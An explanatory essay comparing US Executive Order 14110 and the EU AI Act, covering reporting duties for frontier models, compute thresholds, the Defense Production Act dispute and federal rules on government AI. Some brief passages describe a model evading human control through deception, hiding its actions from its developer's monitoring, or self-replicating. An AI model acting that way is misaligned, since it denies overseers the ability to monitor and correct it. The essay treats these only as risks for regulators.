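# Fundamental rights and systemic risk in one instrument: the US 2023 AI order and the EU AI Act compared

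## The two instruments and the two concerns they joined

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in 2024. Both are general legal instruments on artificial intelligence, and each combines two sets of rules. The rights provisions protect people from discrimination and other rights violations when, for example, an employer, a bank or a public authority uses an AI system to make decisions about them. The frontier-model provisions place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Americans use the terms civil rights and civil liberties, while the term in EU law is fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU's Charter, including non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and an effective remedy.

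Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order after less than fifteen months. The AI Act is still law, although the EU amended it in July 2026 and postponed many of its rights provisions.

### Unfair decisions and dangerous capabilities

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using an algorithm, the "risk classification model", to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when the model flagged a family, officials suspended the benefit and opened an investigation. The civil servant handling the case could not see the information behind the score, and parents who asked what they had got wrong often received no answer. Part of the model was self-learning, so it changed over time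 without a programmer changing it. The authorities had not assessed the model's risks to human rights before using it.

Amnesty International calls this racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for what it called unlawful and discriminatory handling of applicants' dual nationality, according to *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The algorithm was part of a larger scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and under the recovery rules a missing signature could leave a family owing a large sum, payable at once. Amnesty International does not blame the algorithm for all of that harm.

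Private hiring raises the same worry. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) covers a suit that Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. Mobley alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its overview *AI Act* that Europe needs AI rules because people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, and so cannot easily tell whether it treated them unfairly. Its two examples are hiring and public benefits.

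The frontier-model provisions deal with what a model can do, whoever uses it. For example, a general-purpose model that is good enough at programming could find an unnoticed flaw in a widely used program and write software to exploit it. A criminal with little skill could then use the model to try to break into a hospital's network and a thousand others. The order called such a model a "dual-use foundation model". The definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. Its examples included automated hacking, helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control "through means of deception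 or obfuscation". A model that could evade control might hide its actions from its developer's monitoring and continue something the developer had tried to stop. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

The corresponding term in the AI Act is "systemic risk", whose definition the legal scholar Smuha quotes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. In outline, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and has the potential to spread at scale. The harms covered include damage to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The two concerns therefore overlap in EU law, and a developer's safety duties can extend to discrimination.

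The two concerns call for different checks. The Dutch model did harm because of the decisions officials based on its scores, and the same calculation might have hurt nobody in another office. To catch that kind of harm, a regulator has to look at a particular use and the organisation responsible for it, and there may be many thousands of such organisations. A model that can break into networks has that ability wherever it is used, so the natural party to regulate is the developer, preferably before release. Only a handful of companies build models of that size. One model can also raise both concerns, since a company can build a hiring tool on the same general-purpose model that someone else uses to look for software flaws.

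### An executive order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and no legislature votes on it. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress in a statute. Biden used existing statutes to impose requirements on private companies. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defence, to make developers report on their most powerful models, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

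The order therefore bound companies only indirectly. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use statutory powers to require the reports. His definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which he encouraged but did not order to act. The order's closing section also ruled out any new right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so someone whom a federal agency had treated unfairly through its AI system still had to sue under an older statute.

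Executive orders stay in effect after a president leaves office, until a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or a president withdraws them. A new president can normally withdraw an order at once, for any reason and without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush made federal contractors post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

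Congress can cancel an executive order that rests on power it delegated, but it seldom does, because a president who supports the order can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia, and no president can then revoke them without Congress. It did not do this for Biden's AI order as a whole.

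Actions agencies have already taken under an executive order may be harder to reverse than the order itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a summary of congressional research from the end of the Obama presidency, says that how easily a policy can be changed depends on whether it was issued as an executive order, an agency policy statement or an agency rule.

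### An EU regulation

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is binding in full and applies directly in the member states without national parliaments having to pass it again. EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains that regulations can also create rights and obligations for individuals, who can rely on them before national courts. The American order differs sharply in this respect, although how much an individual gains in practice depends on what the particular regulation provides.

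Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a regulation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must then agree on one text. Like a US president, the EU needs a legal basis for its acts. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. Article 16, on personal data, supports certain limits on police use of AI. Smuha identifies two motives for the Act. The EU wanted to fill gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and it feared that member states would split the market by each writing their own AI rules. Article 114 matches the second motive. Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

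The Act directly binds companies that act as providers, who develop or market AI systems and models, or as deployers, who use systems under their own authority. It covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. The highest fines are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

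No single office-holder can revoke the EU AI Act. Parliament and Council can amend or repeal it by the same procedure that produced it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it. The Commission, acting on its own, can alter only non-essential elements, and only where the legislators have given it that power. These safeguards slow change but do not rule it out. The first amendment was complete less than two years after the Act entered into force.

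### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
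| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the US order |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first prohibitions begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for the rules that already apply |

The EU joined the two concerns after the Commission had drafted the Act. The 2021 draft contained no duties for general-purpose models, and Smuha recounts that legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The American order addressed both concerns from the start. Biden signed it while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The EU document guide europeansources.info dates Parliament's negotiating position to 14 June 2023, four and a half months before the signing.

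The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, went through the full legislative procedure. On 16 June, Parliament voted on a text already agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The resulting act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

The two instruments never bound companies at the same time. Both were in force for less than six months, from August 2024 to January 2025, but the AI Act's first duties on providers and deployers began to apply thirteen days after Trump revoked the order.

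### Training compute

Both instruments pick out the most capable models partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, often with the abbreviation FLOP, for floating-point operations. Engineers use a rule of thumb for language models: multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to

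6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The model above falls just below this threshold and would exceed it if trained on twice the text. Biden set his reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, pending a definition from the Secretary of Commerce. His order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the US one in under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the theoretical speed.

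Regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, so they can know before they train a model that it will cross a threshold, whereas they can only test its capabilities once it exists. Compute is also a single number, which leaves less to argue about than a set of test results.

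Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the drafters on both sides allowed for that. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when such advances make it necessary, and can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to update the American criteria regularly. He also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a far smaller model might be dangerous. Compute is of little use as a filter for the rights provisions, because a benefits-scoring algorithm can discriminate even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of this compute.

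### Three senses of "durable"

A law can be durable in some respects and not in others. In the simplest sense, a law is durable if it stays in force without being revoked, repealed or annulled. The order stayed in force until 20 January 2025, and the AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024.

A legal text can be in force before its duties bind anyone. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the Act's rules on listed high-risk uses, including hiring. An employer who uses CV-sorting software in December 2026 is therefore not yet subject to those rules, even though the Act has been law for more than two years.

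The remaining sense is that an authority enforces the duties by asking for documents, investigating and, if necessary, imposing a fine. This too can come later. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the legislators delayed the power to fine them by a year.

Revoking an executive order does not by itself repeal a formal rule that an agency issued under its own statutory powers to carry out the order. Companies must keep complying with the rule until the agency withdraws it or a court or Congress sets it aside.

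## US reporting duties for the most capable models

The order's duties for AI developers are in section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most capable models, starting within 90 days. The Secretary also had to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report on foreign customers. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to stop a model's release.

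### Which models the duties covered

Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a dual-use foundation model by how it was built and what it can do. The model must have tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and be useful in many contexts. It must generally have learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word of a text, without people labelling the examples. It must also be good, or easy to make good, at seriously dangerous tasks. The definition gives the three examples already mentioned: weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and the evasion of human control.

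Discrimination is not among the order's examples of serious risks. The words "such as" leave the list open, but a biased hiring tool would be hard to describe as a serious risk to national security or public health. The order defines red-teaming as a structured search for flaws in which testers behave like adversaries, and "discriminatory outputs" are one kind of flaw they might look for. A developer could therefore have reported findings about bias, but none of the topics Biden listed for the first reports concerned bias.

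Biden wanted reports on planned training too, but a definition based on capability is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. He therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and supplied interim ones, mainly the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a language model with one trillion parameters would cross that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

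The interim conditions set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These models fit the definition poorly because they learn from one kind of data and many have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim conditions therefore seem to have covered some models that the definition did not.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster that met the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence, location and computing power. The machines had to be in a single data centre, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. The reporting duty applied even if nobody had yet trained a large model on the cluster.

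### What developers had to report

Developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the trained parameters), and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them
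- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, for example to improve the results

Weights matter because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision and can try to remove its safeguards.

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming. Until then, developers had to report the results of any tests they had carried out on four topics. Two of these, biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws, correspond to examples in the definition. The others were a model's use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events" and the possibility of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

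### The Defense Production Act

The order cites the Defense Production Act as the basis for these reports but does not name a provision. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles are still in use. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Title I lets agencies allocate materials and services and require companies to prioritise certain orders. Title III lets them pay for more production capacity, and Title VII, among other things, lets them assess the industrial base, meaning the companies on which national defence depends.

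*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, as the main provision behind the reporting duty. The Commerce Department confirmed this in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he thinks this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress added that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls. Biden's order then told the department to use it on AI developers.

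The department still had to connect chatbots with national defence. It argued that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software, and that more capable models would improve these products. The government therefore needed to know, in the department's view, how many companies could build such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It also needed test results, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security information, because an enemy might tamper with a model the armed forces relied on. The department also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

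This last argument is the furthest from an ordinary survey of suppliers, which covers what a company can make for the military. A question about biological weapons concerns the harm people could do with a company's product. The department linked the two by saying that the answers would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

### The dispute over that basis

Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. The Axios article *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) covers a December hearing at which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning. She pointed out that he had not used it to streamline environmental permits for semiconductor production.

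Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made a fuller legal case in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House subcommittee. Chilson argued that the purpose of the Defense Production Act is to get things produced, whereas section 4.2 would produce only "reams of filings" and might discourage production by burdening the developers of large models. Presidents typically use the Act to give government contracts priority, and sometimes to pay for new capacity. Chilson agreed that section 705 was the most relevant provision, but said that officials mostly use it to learn where they need to spend Title III money.

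Chilson also argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency. He said the United States led the world in AI and, according to the order itself, capabilities were advancing rapidly, which is the opposite of a shortage. He took the word "ongoing" as a sign that the administration expected no end to the supposed emergency. Finally, he argued on constitutional grounds that because Congress makes the laws and was then considering 78 AI bills, a president could not settle the matter first with a general reference to the Act.

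The reply relies on section 705, which gives the president power to gather information, expressly for studies of industry. The passage the Commerce Department quotes does not mention an emergency. On this reading, a survey is lawful even if it leads to no new production, because the government must know the state of an industry before deciding whether to support it. The LawAI memo calls the public objections about production and the lack of an emergency "legally dubious". It also notes that Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, and that agencies now use the Act for many kinds of emergency.

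The memo raises a greater concern about permanent reporting. Earlier surveys under section 705 each covered an industry at a single point in time. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to those, saying that peacetime collection of industrial data intruded inappropriately into the lives of business owners. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty was.

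Chilson's objection is therefore much stronger against a standing duty than against a single survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security had surveyed the American AI sector before, most recently in 1994, so another survey required no new theory of the Act. Quarterly reports with no end date, however, had no close precedent. No company had sued by July 2024, when the LawAI memo was being written, so the courts had not had to decide the point. Trump revoked the order six months later, which left little to sue over.

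Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was mild compared with what the statute may allow. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, under which the government may be able to force a company to accept a contract. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

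### Cloud providers and foreign customers

A developer abroad could also train a model by renting American computers over the internet. The Commerce Department's proposal for developers covered US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the country, so it would not have covered a foreign company working from abroad. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cover foreign customers. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, the act lets him investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national.

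The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's formal notice to Congress, relies on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, not a new one for AI. Biden reasoned that foreign hackers might use American cloud services to train models that would help them attack computer systems, and that the government needed records of such training to deal with the emergency.

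President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose two sets of rules. Under the first, a cloud provider would have to report when a foreign customer used its computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, identifying the customer and the training run. The provider could not let a foreign reseller sell its services unless the reseller also reported such training runs. Under the second, providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities and kept records of their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

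The interim test for these models required that the model need more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that the customer train it on a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The rules for American developers required a report for either a large enough model or a large enough cluster.

A proposal the department published in January 2024 would also have required each provider to set up a programme for identifying its foreign customers. LawAI found this use of emergency powers considerably less controversial than the use of the Defense Production Act. That is unsurprising, because the emergency statute is mainly about dealings with foreigners, whereas the Defense Production Act was a less familiar basis for questions about product safety.

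### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the survey at an event at Stanford University. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers now had to share safety test results and other vital information, and report large computing clusters.

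According to LawAI, the department had published no details of the survey's requirements by July. Under Section 705, the government may publish companies' answers only if the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. The announcements therefore do not show how many companies replied or whether any reported a dangerous capability.

In September the department proposed to turn the survey into a standing duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January exercise a "pilot survey". The proposal would have required quarterly notices. By 15 April, for example, a company would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the six months to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions,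 and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The department kept the main threshold but changed some of the other conditions:

| Subject | Interim conditions in the order | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
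| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Capacity of computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Network speed within clusters | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of clusters | A single data centre | No such condition |

The higher network speed threshold would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the location condition could have brought in others that spanned several sites. The proposal would also have counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network, as two operations. Without such a rule, two companies with the same hardware could report totals that differed by a factor of two.

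Few companies would have had to file. The department estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported.

It also stated that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing a list that the research group Epoch AI had published in April 2024. This is good evidence that few if any models in use had crossed 10²⁶ operations by then, but a developer may have crossed the threshold later, in particular during the order's last four months. Companies could still have to report without such a model, because the duties also covered planned training and computing clusters.

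Some public comments asked for more reporting. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, considered quarterly snapshots of limited use without context. It wanted companies to include an overview of their safety and security practices and to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. Under the proposal, a company that discovered a model's unexpected skill at hacking in late April might not have had to describe it until August, after the July notice and the 30 days for answering questions. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected instead to the use of compute thresholds to decide who must report, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

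Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the order 101 days later. The department does not appear to have finalized either the developer rule or the cloud rule in that time. The delay mattered because only a final rule could have outlasted the order. Even a final rule would have rested on a temporary statute. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress then extended it by only a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal AI policy in July 2026 as largely voluntary, and raises mandatory testing before release as a question for Congress.

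### No safety standard and no approval before release

Under section 4.2, a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model unchanged. The order set no level of danger above which a company had to change or withhold a model, and it required no waiting period between the report and the release. NIST's guidelines were meant to promote "consensus industry standards", but section 4.2 did not require companies to follow them before selling a model.

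The order is less clear on whether companies had to run tests at all. Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quotes, read section 4.2 as a duty to conduct tests based on federal regulations. The text partly supports this reading, since companies had to report how their models performed in red-team testing based on NIST guidance, and a company that never tested would have no performance to report. For the period before that guidance, however, Biden asked only for the results of tests that a company had conducted. The department also proposed to require results without adding a separate duty to test.

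Section 705 would have been a poor basis for stricter rules because it is a power to collect information. LawAI concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. Its memo describes a possible route through Title I, in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licence conditions, but LawAI considers this unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act.

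The reports could still have helped officials, who might have learned of a dangerous model months before its release. Officials could then have strengthened the defences of the systems it threatened or tried to persuade the developer to wait. They would have needed a separate power to force a delay, because section 4.2's reporting duties did not give them one.

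## US civil-rights provisions and rules for government use of AI

Section 4.2 of the order put reporting duties on AI developers, but Biden imposed no comparable duties on the employers, landlords and lenders whose AI systems might discriminate. He relied instead on existing civil-rights laws. He told several departments to coordinate the enforcement of those laws and explain how they apply to AI, and he encouraged independent regulators to do similar work. His strictest rules on rights covered only the federal government's own use of AI.

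### Guidance under existing law

Section 7 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, first directed the Attorney General to support other agencies in enforcing existing laws against AI-related discrimination and to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days. The Attorney General also had a year to report on the use of AI in criminal justice, including in bail, sentencing and predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to forecast where crime will occur. The report had to recommend safeguards and limits for law enforcement agencies, but these recommendations would not be binding.

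The order gave two departments 180 days to address the use of automated systems in public benefits. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for benefits that states and localities administer, including notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department funds food assistance, had to issue guidance so that officials could audit the logic behind an individual decision, which Dutch officials could not do in the childcare scandal.

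For the private economy, the order gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. It gave the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development 180 days to explain how screening tenants by criminal, eviction or credit records can break federal law, and how fair housing law applies to advertisements that algorithms target. Section 8 added work on schools and health care, including a central system for tracking clinical errors caused by AI, among them errors that harm patients through bias.

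Guidance of this kind explains how an agency reads a statute. Companies may change their behaviour because they expect the agency to act on its reading, but guidance cannot add a duty that the statute lacks. Biden's order therefore did not change a private employer's legal duty not to discriminate. A job applicant in Derek Mobley's position still had to sue under the older statutes.

### Requests to independent regulators

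Congress set up the independent regulatory agencies to be partly independent of the president, and section 3(a) exempted them from the order's instructions. Section 8 encouraged them to consider using their full range of powers to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. It also suggested that they consider new rules and clarify companies' responsibility to check the AI services they buy.

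Section 7.3 was more specific about lending, encouraging the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the companies they regulate to test their underwriting models, which help decide who gets a loan, for bias against protected groups. On tenant screening, the order required the Housing Secretary to issue guidance ("shall") but only encouraged the consumer bureau's director to do so ("is encouraged to").

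Regulators could have ignored these requests without breaking any rule. But the requests had more potential than the guidance to change private companies' duties, because some of these regulators can write binding rules. If the consumer bureau had required lenders to test for bias, for example, the requirement would have drawn its legal force from the bureau's own statutes, not from the order.

### M-24-10 and its legal basis

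Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 150 days to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), issued them on the last day, 28 March 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum usually known as M-24-10.

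OMB's guidance on government AI had a legal basis in statute as well as in the order. Congress had already told OMB to write such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that OMB published a 26-page draft two days after Biden signed the order, so work on it must have begun earlier. They trace many of its practices to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper. Friedler worked on both documents.

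The 2022 act also requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. A coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) relied on these statutes when it urged the Trump administration to keep the inventories and the minimum practices for managing risk. Its case is clearest for the inventories, which the act expressly requires, because Congress left OMB more room to decide what the practices should contain.

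The statutes also widened the memorandum's reach because they define "agency" to include independent regulators. Young's rules therefore covered the Securities and Exchange Commission's own AI systems, even though the order did not treat the commission as an agency. The rules did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. Federal agencies also did not have to impose the practices on states and other recipients of federal grants, so a state benefits office could use federal money without being subject to M-24-10.

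### Which uses affected rights

Young defined "rights-impacting AI" as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. A separate category, "safety-impacting AI", covered uses that could endanger, for example, human life, the environment or critical infrastructure.

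An appendix listed purposes that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. They included:

- identifying criminal suspects, predicting reoffending and recognising faces in public places
- assessing immigrants and asylum seekers for risk
- screening job applicants and tenants
- scoring credit and choosing whom to audit
- deciding who may receive government benefits, and detecting benefit fraud
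- assessing whether a parent is suitable to have custody of a child

Young wrote that having few parameters or little training data should not make a system too simple to count as AI, although the definition excluded software that only follows rules written by people.

Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could rebut the presumption for a particular system after documenting a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. For example, an agency that used a hiring tool only to correct the formatting of CVs might have shown that the tool's output was not a principal basis for any decision about an applicant.

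### Testing, notice and appeal

Before using a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the risks and the people most affected, and the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The agency also had to test the system in conditions close to real use and have an independent reviewer check the results. The reviewer could work for the same agency but could not have worked directly on the system's development.

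Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the real-world tests at least once a year and train the staff who acted on its output. Staff also had to decide which actions the system could not take without additional human oversight.

Further practices applied only to rights-impacting systems. An agency had to measure whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and consider whether an apparently neutral input acted as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. It also had to consult affected communities. When AI led to an adverse decision about someone, the agency had to notify that person and, where applicable, explain the right to appeal. It had to offer human review and a way to opt out of the AI for a human alternative, but both duties applied only "where practicable" and consistent with other law.

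Agencies had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. This standard was wider than existing anti-discrimination law. The duty to stop using a system was narrower, because it referred to discrimination against protected classes, the groups that federal law protects.

A US federal agency using a model like the Dutch one would have had to presume that it was rights-impacting, because detecting benefit fraud was on the list of such uses. Staff would have had to examine whether citizenship worked as a proxy for race or national origin. A family that lost its benefit because of the score would normally have been notified and able to appeal to a human reviewer. The family could not have insisted on opting out, since Young exempted systems used solely to detect fraud from that requirement.

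Friedler and Selbst compare M-24-10's fixed list of practices with a Canadian questionnaire that turns an agency's answers into a risk score. Canadian officials can lower the score by describing measures that reduce risk, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Under M-24-10, by contrast, an agency that had tested a system thoroughly still had to give notice of adverse decisions unless it had a waiver.

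### Waivers, extensions and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using any system that did not comply. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB could also grant an agency one non-renewable extension of up to a year if the agency explained why it could not comply in time and how it would limit the risks in the meantime.

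The Chief AI Officer also had the job of promoting AI within the agency, so an official who wanted a new system to succeed could be the one deciding whether to waive a safeguard. Young tried to limit this conflict by requiring officers to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and agencies to publish summaries where the law allowed. But M-24-10 gave the public no rights, so a person who had received no notice could not sue under the memorandum to obtain it, and enforcement was left to OMB.

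Early compliance was patchy. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found plans from 31 of 50 agencies, and many of the plans mostly repeated the memorandum. The Social Security Administration's plan did not mention Insight, a tool that alerts staff to possible problems in disability benefit cases. In an earlier survey by the agency's inspector general, 20 percent of responding staff who used Insight reported problems with the accuracy of its alerts.

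FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reports that 37 agencies disclosed 1,757 uses in their inventories, including planned and retired ones. Agencies classed 227 as affecting rights or safety, and 145 of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), 206 of the 227 received extensions. In deciding whether to grant them, OMB considered whether taking a system offline would interrupt critical government work.

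The federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana (2025), wrote in *AI in Action* that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", although it had granted them in nine cases out of ten. She reported that agencies had nonetheless completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. However, only about half of the rights-impacting uses had an established way for individuals to appeal or opt out.

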